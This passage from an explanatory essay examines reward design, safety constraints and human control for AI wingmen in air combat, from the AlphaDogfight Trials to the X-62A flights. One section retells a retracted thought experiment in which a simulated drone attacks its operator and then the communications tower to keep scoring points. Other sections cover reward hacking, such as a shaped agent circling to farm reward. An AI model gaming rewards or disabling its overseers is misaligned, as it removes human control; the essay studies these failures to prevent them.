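| Falls by 10 percentage points | 70% | Any chance will do |
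| Stays the same | 80% | 20% |
| Rises by 10 percentage points | 90% | 60% |
| Rises by 20 percentage points | Never worth it | Never worth it |

A cheap wingman can attack at much worse odds than an expensive one if its absence doesn't endanger the tanker. If leaving raises the tanker's risk by 20 percentage points, the expected loss from that added risk equals the full value of the kill, and the wingman's low price no longer matters. A commander may therefore be wrong to send even an aircraft they are willing to lose.

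The sign of q depends on whether the enemy fighter is the only threat or a decoy to draw the escorts away. A human wingman would guess which from the enemy's behaviour, the briefing and what the lead says.

### Wingmen that need not come home

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is for uncrewed fighters that fly with crewed ones. Browne and colleagues, who criticise the plan, trace its history. In 2022 the service described these aircraft as much less expensive than crewed fighters and able to operate autonomously. By December 2023 senior Pentagon leaders had made air-to-air combat the immediate priority, with reconnaissance and other roles as later possibilities, and the service planned for 1,000 aircraft. Part of the reasoning was that cheap aircraft without pilots could absorb losses or distract the enemy, so the wingman's purpose includes being sacrificed for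 the lead.

The Air Force changed its mind about how independent CCAs should be. In early 2023, its leaders wanted them to operate "untethered", because an enemy would try to jam their communications. By late 2024, they wanted nearby aircraft within line of sight to control CCAs tightly. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that a CCA that lost communications would by default return to base, which would take it out of the fight.

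Air Force doctrine asks airmen who lose contact with their commanders to carry on in line with the commanders' intent, but under Kendall's default, an uncrewed wingman that loses contact goes home. In the tanker scene, an enemy could therefore remove half the escort by jamming its radio link. But an aircraft that goes home is predictable and unlikely to shoot the wrong target on the way, so the default is sensible if commanders don't trust a machine to interpret their intent.

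Browne and colleagues regard the change as a retreat that the Air Force never openly acknowledged. They also worry that the service has committed itself too early. In July 2024 it paused work on its next crewed fighter, partly because of cost and partly, it said, because of advances in autonomy. It reinstated the fighter in March 2025, when its budget plans still had spending on autonomous combat aircraft rising sharply from 2026 to 2029.

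An uncrewed wingman that carries weapons also comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The policy exempts unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover a CCA that only carried sensors or acted as a decoy. Designers of armed systems must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any decision to use force. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 edition, the people who use such weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions, so simulated fights with perfect information would not be enough.

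The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, points out that the Pentagon has never clarified what "appropriate levels" of human judgement means. A lead who approves every shot by an AI wingman is plainly exercising judgement, but it is debatable whether a lead who sets firing limits before take-off and trusts the machine to apply them is doing so, though leads already work this way with human wingmen.

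US policy is also changing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it. Humans now start each action, but the new text describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor it. It also raises the possibility that future wars will require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the story, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update its policy on weapons autonomy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons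 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### Should the pilot manage the battle?

DARPA planned for ACE's AI to fly the aircraft while the pilot ran the battle. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the programme, told Aviation Week that dogfighting suits a learning algorithm because it is "a closed-world problem", but that machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions of battle management. He imagined a skilled pilot moving from one type of aircraft to another without long retraining, because the AI would handle the controls. He also quoted a former commander of the Air Force Warfare Center who wanted to spend less time "training fingers" and more "training brains".

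The conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021) present the same idea by quoting a 2018 military plan for uncrewed systems, in which the human moves from operator towards "mission manager". Javorsek considered it debatable where the human should sit in relation to the machine's decisions, but thought it beyond debate that pilots without AI help would lose to an enemy who had it. He was making the case for his own programme, and his evidence for that claim came largely from the Trials, which tested machines against people but never people working with machines.

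Manoeuvring affects risk, so the proposed division of labour is hard to maintain, even though rules of engagement and acceptable risk seem to belong to the manager and manoeuvre to the machine. An agent that presses a head-on attack from 800 feet to 500 feet is risking the aircraft. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, this takes a fifth of a second, too little time for a manager to step in. Human judgement therefore has to be built into the limits that the machine follows, and an engineer may have set those limits years earlier, rather than the pilot in the fight.

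Browne and colleagues doubt that a pilot could do the manager's job. Air combat already takes nearly all of a pilot's attention, and supervising unreliable machines would take more. An enemy would also have good reason to target an aircraft that controls several others, since shooting it down or jamming it would remove them all from the fight.

They also think optimists misunderstand what the pilot would be managing. No cockpit display gives a fully accurate picture of a battle. Sensors may show friendly aircraft as enemies, or aircraft where none exist, and enemies try to make this worse. Experienced pilots often recognise when they don't understand a situation, and look for more information or act to reduce the risk. A machine that is confidently wrong would pass its mistakes on to the pilot. This is their most serious doubt, because a lead can only delegate to a wingman whose reports are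 reliable.

Pilots disagree about what they want from an AI wingman. Banger hoped for a predictive wingman, which he thought would make a pair or a group of four more lethal, and he told Aviation Week that he expected the human pilot's role to be refined, not to disappear. He was speaking just after the match, about a machine that nobody had built. Browne and his colleagues, who have thousands of flying hours between them, would rather the Air Force first proved autonomy on simpler jobs such as reconnaissance and transport.

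Much of a manager's workload would depend on how well the wingmen communicate. In the F-16 handbook, the U.S. Air Force warns human wingmen against radio calls that report a radar contact without its position, altitude or movement, because the lead then has to ask for the rest. A lead with several uncrewed wingmen might have to ask each of them during a fight.

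## How can a commander's wishes be written into a reward?

The simplest way to combine several wishes is to give each one a term, multiply each term by a weight and add up the results. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, builds its reward this way. Its terms include pursuit geometry, altitude, missile launches, evasion, survival and the final result. The designer sets the weights, and a weight of zero switches a term off.

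Choosing weights means choosing how much of one thing to give up for another. Take a tactic built on head-on attacks that destroys the enemy in 80 per cent of fights and loses its own aircraft in the other 20 per cent, as Heron's agent did in its 16–4 final against Lockheed's. Suppose a more patient tactic destroys the enemy in 55 per cent of fights, loses its aircraft in 5 per cent and ends the rest without a result. The patient figures are invented, and Heron's 80 per cent might not hold against other opponents. If a kill earns 1 and a loss costs w, the average reward per fight is

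head-on tactic: 0.80 − 0.20w

patient tactic: 0.55 − 0.05w

| Cost of a loss (w) | Head-on tactic | Patient tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The two tactics are equally good when the penalty for a loss is 1.67 times the reward for a kill. Above that ratio, an algorithm that finds the best policy will produce a patient pilot, and below it an aggressive one, even if nothing else in the training changes.

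Several published air-combat rewards are on the aggressive side, weighting a kill as heavily as a loss. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), which simulates fights between small teams, gives an agent +200 for shooting down an enemy and −200 when an enemy missile shoots it down. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy that directs its aircraft +1 for a kill and −1 for a loss. Toubman's *Calculated Moves* (2020), a Leiden University thesis on simulated opponents for pilot training, describes a design by Leuenberger and Wiering that looks more cautious, with +5 for each bullet that hits and −25 for losing the aircraft. But it took five hits to destroy an aircraft, so a kill also earned 25.

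Another design in Toubman's review, by Yao and colleagues, counts a win as 1, a draw as a third and a loss as 0. Compared with a draw, a win adds two-thirds and a loss subtracts one-third, so a loss weighs half as much as a win. This result score makes up 70 per cent of the total. A further 20 per cent depends on how much of the fight the agent spends untracked by a radar or missile, and 10 per cent on how many of its missiles hit. With the figures above and equal missile scores, the head-on tactic leads by 0.08, but the patient tactic overtakes it if it keeps the agent untracked for about 41 percentage points more of the fight.

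Some weights imply preferences that nobody would defend. In the fighting policies of Selmonaj and colleagues, a kill earned a reward of between 1 and 2, while the penalty was 2 for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for flying off the edge of the map. Taken literally, leaving the map was more than twice as bad as shooting down a friend, which two kills could make up for even at the minimum reward. The researchers also wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but their printed formula adds the share already used, so an agent trained on it would earn more for a kill with its last rounds than with its first. This may be a misprint.

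Self-play makes equal weights convenient, because designers can give one side the negative of the other's reward. Emanuele Greco's thesis *ACE - Autonomous Combat Environment*, a Politecnico di Milano project unconnected with DARPA's programme of the same initials, compares such a "zero-sum" reward with one that isn't. In the zero-sum version, both agents get 0 whether they destroy each other or fight evenly and nothing happens, although a commander would consider losing a crewed F-16 in a collision worse than an uneventful fight.

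Greco preferred the other version, which has separate penalties for taking damage, losing the aircraft and flying at unsafe altitudes, because agents had learned better from it in earlier experiments. Two agents trained against each other with this reward, and over ten test fights one landed an average of 15.0 shots per fight and the other 1.7. Both had the same reward, so the imbalance came from self-play and doesn't show which reward was better.

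### Checking a reward for faults

If the commander wants the agent to attack only when its chance of winning is at least p, the designer can rearrange the earlier formula to get a loss weight of p/(1 − p). The break-even weight of 1.67 corresponds to a 62.5 per cent chance of winning.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning in reverse, to find out which preferences an existing reward contains. This is one of eight "sanity checks" the paper applies to published rewards for self-driving cars. A simpler check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards for which the calculation was possible gave the crash the higher total.

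The other two rewards failed the check that involves chance. Knox and colleagues looked for the probability p at which a reward is indifferent between staying parked and setting out:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

where G is the total reward for a journey. They converted p into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

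The same check works on the reward that the organisers supplied with the Trials' simulation, which was the opponent's average damage, or zero if the agent was destroyed. Suppose the agent can guarantee a draw by staying out of range. A draw and a loss both earn 0, while a win earns more than 0. The equation balances only at p = 0, so an agent maximising this reward should prefer any chance of a kill to a safe draw. In their 2022 paper, Pope and colleagues print the formula without the zero for a destroyed agent. That version is worse, because an agent that did a little damage and was then shot down would outscore one that stayed out of range, much as the driving rewards gave a crash a higher score than a parked car.

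Counting only wins and losses, as the contest did, is less extreme because it puts the indifference point at 50 per cent. The check does not show how a particular team's agent behaved, since each team could train on its own reward.

Knox and colleagues also treat trial and error as a warning sign, because a reward tuned that way may suit only the algorithm and tests its designers used. All eight research groups that described their reward design to them had trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. Lockheed's engineers worked similarly. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few recorded fights, and the engineers reshaped the rewards until the behaviour looked right. But the engineers published their formulas, discount factor and time steps, which nine of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely did not fully report.

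A heavy penalty for losing can hinder training. An untrained agent loses most of its fights, so with a loss weight of 4 it may learn to run away and never practise attacking. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem in cars that learn not to move. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final policy is still trained on the true reward. They also suggest stating driving rewards in money, which would force designers to compare unlike things on one scale. In air combat, a pilot would be harder to price than an uncrewed wingman.

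### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

Even with well-chosen weights, designers usually add shaping rewards to speed up learning, and these can change which policy is best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so it scores more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Similarly, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards its goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

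Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a hill. Moving from s to the next situation s′ earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Klassen gives the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3, so going forward and back costs 2 in total, exactly as it did without shaping.

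The proof is short. Add up the extra rewards over a whole fight, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the fight ends, the potential of the final state must be zero for this to hold. The starting state does not depend on what the agent does next, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, can make a worse policy look best in some problems.

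None of Lockheed's terms has this form, although Pope and colleagues cite the 1999 paper. The relative position term rewards an agent at every step for being behind its opponent, whereas a potential would reward it once for getting there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding the value of a situation and rewarding an improvement in it. Ten seconds on an opponent's tail is 500 steps, which at about +1 a step and a discount factor of 0.99 is worth about 99 after discounting. If Φ were 1 on the tail and 0 in an even position, the same ten seconds would add less than 0.01.

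The closure term comes closest to being potential-based, because closure rate summed over time gives the total change in distance, and distance could serve as a potential. But Lockheed's engineers multiplied the term by factors that depend on angle and range, so the agent collects reward for closing in from behind and loses almost none of it if the gap reopens while it is in front. In principle, it could circle to collect reward repeatedly, as the bicycle did. There is no sign that PHANG-MAN did this, perhaps because it also had strong rewards for shooting.

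*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes its reward for reducing the distance to a destination as potential-based, but the formula leaves out the discount factor γ, so the guarantee holds only if γ is exactly 1. Otherwise the agent receives a small extra penalty at each step for being far from the destination, which is probably harmless in a navigation task.

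Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note that Ng and colleagues proved the guarantee for a single agent in a fixed environment. In self-play, it covers training against a frozen opponent but not training in which both sides learn. More importantly, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that policy is undesirable. If the original reward were the contest's damage rule, a perfectly chosen potential would still lead to an agent that attacked head-on whenever it expected to win.

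A designer therefore has to decide which terms are goals and which are hints. Being behind the enemy is a hint, because a commander cares about it only as a way to win safely. Being in formation may be a goal, since a lead wants to know where the wingman is. A penalty for every second out of position would then be correct, and turning it into a potential would remove what the lead asked for.

### Limits that no reward can outweigh

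An agent that maximises a weighted sum will break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. In the head-on pass worked out earlier, with both aircraft turning away, leaving a gap of 100 feet instead of 500 raises the damage from 0.14 to 0.60. If the penalty for entering the 500-foot bubble is worth less than 0.46 of an opponent's health, the agent will enter it on every such pass.

Designers can instead treat the rule as a constraint and look for the policy that earns the most reward without breaking it. They can also enforce the rule in flight with run-time assurance, a separate system that overrides the agent when it is about to break a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such technique, control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16 and cites an industry standard for run-time assurance on aircraft.

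A barrier function h measures how far the aircraft is from a limit. The safety system changes the agent's command only when it has to, so that h never shrinks faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For a hard deck at 1,000 feet, h is the aircraft's height above the deck. With an illustrative α of 0.2 per second, an aircraft may descend at up to 1,000 feet per second when it is at 6,000 feet, up to 200 at 2,000 feet, and up to 20 at 1,100 feet. A real system also has to allow for the time an aircraft needs to change its path.

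Training rules work well as constraints because designers can change a constraint without changing the reward and retraining the agent. They could keep a 500-foot bubble in peacetime and a smaller one in war. But an agent that has never practised with a limit may keep starting attacks that the safety system cuts short. A lone shooter that respects the 500-foot bubble does almost no damage head-on, so it would have to learn another way to win. The limit should therefore apply during the agent's training too. Constraints also need a clear line to enforce, which altitude and distance limits have but an order such as "protect the lead" lacks.

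A story from 2023 shows what can go wrong when a designer relies on penalties alone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, subject to a human operator's approval. When the operator refused a target, the drone attacked the operator because the refusal kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real test, but Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that he had been describing a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

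The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system has behaved. A reinforcement-learning agent could learn to attack its operator only by trying it, so the simulation would have to contain an operator that the drone could attack. But the arithmetic behind the story is sound. Suppose a drone earns 10 points per site and the operator refuses four sites out of ten. The drone earns 60 points by obeying and 100 without the operator. If the penalty for attacking the operator is below 40 points, the attack still raises the drone's score. With a larger penalty, the drone can still gain 40 points by cutting the radio link, which carries no penalty.

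A penalty for destroying the tower would still let the drone gain by attacking another communications link. A better correction is to award points only for sites the operator has approved, so a drone that silences its operator can earn nothing more. Frank Kendall's default for uncrewed wingmen, which sends an aircraft home if it loses contact, would also remove the benefit of silencing the operator.

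### A choice of policies

No single weighting suits every mission, so designers can train several policies and let a person or another policy choose between them. In Selmonaj and colleagues' system, each aircraft has a fighting policy and an escape policy, and a "commander" policy orders it to escape or to attack one of the three nearest opponents. They trained the fighting and escape policies against opponents of increasing skill, over five levels, then froze them and trained the commander. The commander was a neural network, but a human lead could give the same orders.

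The escape policy earned 0.01 a step when it was more than 13 km from its opponents and lost 0.01 when it was within 6 km. It was also penalised for leaving the map and for destroying a friendly aircraft, but it had no reward for staying with one. A wingman given this order would leave its lead behind, although pilots learn to leave a fight together. Another weakness was that the commander earned 0.1 for each decision to attack from a favourable position, so ten such decisions were worth as much as a kill.

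In principle, a pilot could also take over from the selector in Lockheed's PHANG-MAN, but the selector chose between policies ten times a second, far faster than a person could. A pilot could instead set the style of a whole fight and leave the switching to the selector.

Knox and colleagues also suggest making the context part of what the agent observes. A designer could give the agent the loss weight w as an input and train it on many values. Before take-off, the lead would set w to 4 for a crewed aircraft or 0.25 for an expendable one, and the same policy would fight differently. The agent would need enough practice at each setting, and the lead would need some idea of how the agent fights at a given setting.

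EpiSci, one of the eight Trials teams, made a similar choice for a customer who did not want the best possible fighter. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes a flight over southern California in which Dan Robinson, a former Royal Air Force pilot and the head of Red Six Aerospace, fought a simulated Chinese J-20 that his visor projected into the sky. EpiSci's software, which combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules, flew the J-20. Chris Gentile, an EpiSci vice president, said the company could limit the agent to behaviour useful for teaching beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," he said, and the agent could still react to the pilot's tactics and mistakes.

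That is the company's own account, and The Batch doesn't explain whether the limits came from the reward, the rules or both. But the case shows that a customer may want something very different from winning. Toubman defines desirable behaviour for a training opponent as whatever gives the trainees the most training value. By that definition, an agent that destroyed every student at the first merge would be a bad training opponent, even if it had a perfect score in the Trials.

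### Learning a reward from pilots

Pilots can often recognise good flying more easily than they can write a formula for it. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for acrobatic drone flight matched people's preferences between two flights only 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

They learned the reward from people's choices instead. In preference learning, people compare pairs of short flights, and an algorithm fits a reward that gives the preferred flight the higher total. The usual model is

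probability of preferring A to B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the learned total for a flight. If A's total is 1 higher than B's, the model expects people to choose A 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains on the fitted reward. Merk and colleagues fitted several reward models at once and used the disagreements between them to decide what the agent should explore. Their agents reached 88.4 per cent of the performance of agents trained on a hand-shaped reward, against 55.2 per cent for a standard preference method, and flew the manoeuvres on a real quadrotor without further training.

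Drone acrobatics involve no enemy. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) comes closer to air combat, with a simulated jet that either flies in formation with a friendly aircraft or outmanoeuvres a hostile one. The learned reward uses 30 features chosen with aerospace engineers and is a tree, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. A commander could check this reward more easily than one stored in a neural network. The simulator used simplified physics and was only a proof of concept.

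Designers can also infer a reward from how pilots fly. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) distinguishes imitation, which copies a pilot's actions, from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain them. An agent trained on the inferred reward can pursue the pilot's aim without repeating the pilot's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021) tested the idea on 36 simulated engagements and found that the learned rewards helped predict which strategy had produced the behaviour. This is some evidence that rewards inferred from combat carry information about intent, though predicting a strategy is easier than carrying it out.

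The difficulty for a wingman is that many different aims can explain the same flight, and Toubman warns that the algorithm may infer the wrong one. An algorithm that learned from practice fights, for instance, could treat the training rules as part of what pilots want in war. Learning from pilots' preferences has the same problem, since pilots who have spent years getting behind opponents may prefer fights that look like their training. Designers would have to tell the pilots which mission they were judging, and probably collect separate preferences for practice and for combat.

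Toubman also describes inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. An agent can then act more cautiously in very different situations. In the Trials, nobody had thought to penalise damage to the winner, and an agent using this method would not have taken that omission as approval.

A language model can turn a commander's written wishes into a reward. It reads the description and a list of the simulator's variables, then writes a formula. Engineers train an agent with that formula and return the results so the model can revise it. A search found no published air-combat experiment that had done this. The process resembles the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise, but it is faster, so a reward could come to fit the test fights before anyone had checked which behaviour it rewarded. *Automating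 Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* instead uses a model to provide hints through a potential. A bad potential might slow the agent's learning, but because of the 1999 theorem it wouldn't change which policy is best.

### Rewarding a team

When several aircraft fight as a team, designers must also decide which agents get the reward. If each agent is rewarded only for its own kills, a wingman whose head-on pass sets up its partner's shot gets nothing. If all the agents share one reward, that wingman gets credit, but so does an agent that left while the others fought.

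*DRG-MAPPO* combines shared and individual rewards. All the aircraft share the rewards for results, while the aiming and missile terms apply to each one separately. To avoid over-engineering, the reward includes no terms for cooperation, such as several aircraft attacking one target. *DRG-MAPPO* relies on its network, which assigns changing roles to the aircraft, to produce cooperation instead. This keeps the reward short, but a commander has no weight for adjusting cooperative behaviour. The individual terms may also work against teamwork, because a wingman that draws a missile away from its lead receives the missile penalty and gains only if the team later benefits.

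*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives +1,000 for a victory and −1,000 for a defeat at the end of the fight, along with similar aiming and missile terms. The victory bonus is the same whether all of the team's aircraft survive or only one. Toubman found a subtler fault in the reward for time spent untracked. When two aircraft fight one, one of the pair may put itself in danger so that the other gets a shot, and this reward would penalise that. He replaced the reward with one based on the length of the fight.

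A commander with a crewed lead and cheap wingmen also needs a different penalty for losing each type of aircraft. *DRG-MAPPO* gives a single value for a death. The tanker scene from the previous section could supply the numbers for a shared reward: +1 for each enemy fighter shot down, −0.25 for losing a cheap wingman, −4 for losing the crewed lead and −5 for losing the tanker. An agent trained on this reward would have to learn from practice fights that leaving the tanker sometimes gets the tanker shot down, because the reward includes no instruction to guard it.

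It would learn this only if the practice fights included enemies that try to lure the escorts away. If every simulated attack involved a single fighter, no second fighter would threaten the tanker, and the agent would learn to chase. The −5 would still be in the reward, but the agent would rarely have reason to act on it.

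## What changed when the agents flew real aircraft?

ACE changed its simulated fights before its agents flew real aircraft. In February 2021, six months after the Trials, Johns Hopkins APL hosted a simulated contest in which two friendly F-16s fought one enemy. The agents had a missile for longer shots as well as the gun, and APL was extending its simulation to two-against-two fights.

With a partner in the fight, an agent could shoot down a friendly aircraft, and missiles make that much more likely. Under the Air Force's T-38C manual, a partner is to stay out of a zone about 2,100 feet across at two nautical miles, while the Trials' gun cone was never more than about 105 feet across. Stephen Vance, who led APL's work on ACE, said the new simulation added "missiles and safety considerations", but APL did not describe the limits on firing near a friendly aircraft. An agent may have lost points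 for endangering its partner, or the simulation may have blocked the shot.

APL expected the next phase to include live dogfights between small drones later in 2021. In the phase after that, an AI agent would fly an L-39, a full-size jet trainer, against real opponents in late 2023 and 2024. APL was already moving algorithms onto small aircraft of its own to prepare.

DARPA then skipped the small drones and went straight to a full-size fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE after Javorsek, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this had saved a year or more. Unlike a small drone, the X-62A carried a crew, so ACE needed its safety arrangements in place from the first flight.

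### The first flights

AI agents first flew the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and AFRL's own programme for longer-range combat. ACE's agents flew dogfights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Both programmes' agents had to stay inside the real boundaries of the test airspace.

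EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL supplied ACE's agents. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in the Trials, and in 2021 Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, whose agent Falco won them in 2020. The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) notes that the official announcements did not name Falco among the agents that flew. Shield AI did fly an agent, but there is no published evidence that it was developed from Falco.

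Hefron reported no major problems, but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not describe. Engineers could respond quickly because the X-62A let them switch agents in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours.

### Why a trained policy behaves differently in the air

A learned policy is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training. Its neural networks still produce an action when an input is far outside that range, but training has not shaped that action to be sensible. A real aircraft can produce unfamiliar inputs if, for example, its engine responds more slowly or its controls are slightly stronger than in the simulation.

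*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a failure with an ordinary cause on a smaller, uncrewed aircraft. The policy was trained to steer the aircraft into a target, and one of its inputs was the time since the engagement started. In simulation, this number stayed small because each practice run ended. In flight tests, the software ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the clock kept counting between attempts. The number soon exceeded any value from training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The input had not been helping the policy make decisions, so leaving it out did no harm.

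This mistake was in how people ran the test, so it would have happened even if the simulated aircraft had been perfect. To guard against errors in the simulated aircraft, the researchers used domain randomisation, varying the simulator's properties by up to 30 per cent during training. The policy therefore had to learn to fly many slightly different aircraft and could not depend on the quirks of one.

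The interceptor swung its nose heavily from side to side even in level flight, both in simulation and in the air. The researchers suspected that this helped it find the target again after its sensor lost it. A successful transfer can therefore carry an unexpected habit from the simulator into a real aircraft, and a better simulator would not remove it.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the company's account of its work on the X-62A, also reports that simulation does not match flight exactly. Shield AI tested each agent first in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in supervised flight. Between flights, its engineers changed the agents based on the test pilots' feedback.

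### Fighting a crewed F-16

In September 2023, AI agents flying the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16 for the first time. According to an Air Force news release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

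The 1,200 miles per hour is probably the closing speed of two aircraft flying at about 600 each. At that speed, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A magazine report gives Mach 2, which is about the F-16's top speed and even less likely to be the speed of one aircraft in a turning fight.

Kohler counts 21 test flights in total and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says the 21 flights came before the dogfights. Copp's Associated Press report, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (2024), counts about two dozen dogfight flights between September 2023 and early May 2024. If the magazine is right, the X-62A had flown about 45 times for ACE by then. The published sources do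 not settle whether the 21 flights include the dogfights.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while AI agents flew it against a crewed F-16. The flight lasted about an hour. According to Copp, who watched it, the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour, pulled 5 G, and came within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft, nearly nose to nose. A test pilot sat behind Kendall and could have taken over. Kendall said he started each engagement with a button on his stick and saw three versions of the AI in 10 or 12 different set-ups.

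### What became of the head-on attack?

Shield AI's agents flew under much stricter limits than the agents in the Trials did. The company lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among its "knock-it-off" criteria, the conditions under which everyone stops fighting.

| | AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | X-62A fights, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
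| Minimum separation | None | 1,000 feet |
| Closest reported approach | Within 100 feet | 2,000 feet in 2023; within 1,000 feet in May 2024 |
| Weapons | Gun | Simulated gun and short-range missile (May 2024) |
| Information about the opponent | Perfect | Perfect |
| Published result against a human | 5–0 | None |

Heron's 2020 tactic was already nearly worthless under a 500-foot limit, and a 1,000-foot limit would have made it useless. On the same assumptions as before, a shooter that gets no help from the other aircraft must start turning about 3,900 feet away, before it is in gun range. If both aircraft turn away, they can wait until they are about 2,800 feet apart, but the shooter will have done less than 0.01 damage by then. If the agents trained under the same limit, no penalty for head-on attacks was needed to discourage the tactic.

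An agent could still benefit from pointing at its opponent from the front, because the ban on forward-quarter attacks applies to guns and the May 2024 fights also allowed simulated short-range missiles. Kendall said both sides were trying to fly the best possible path "so you can get a missile off". Nose-to-nose engagements in the X-62A may therefore have been contests to take the first missile shot, which is closer to how pilots expect a real merge to go. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published which weapons the agents used or from what angles.

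If the Associated Press figure of "within 1,000 feet" is literally correct, the aircraft would have broken Shield AI's limit. A reporter may have rounded the distance, or the team may have relaxed the limit by then. Either way, the aircraft could have stayed outside the 500 feet the Air Force requires in ordinary practice.

In early flights, the test pilots found Shield AI's agent "too aggressive" as it closed in for a gunshot, a fault that resembled the behaviour of the 2020 agents. They suggested a rule of thumb that limited how fast the agent should approach at each range. Engineers added this limit to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved at the next test events.

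Shield AI did not publish the rule, but its general shape is easy to illustrate. Let the greatest allowed closing speed, in feet per second, be

0.2 × (range − 1,000)

with the range in feet. The agent may then close at 400 feet per second from 3,000 feet, 100 from 1,500, and not at all from 1,000. This has the same form as the barrier functions in the previous section, with h as the distance left before the separation limit. A head-on pass at 1,500 feet per second breaks the rule almost fourfold at 3,000 feet.

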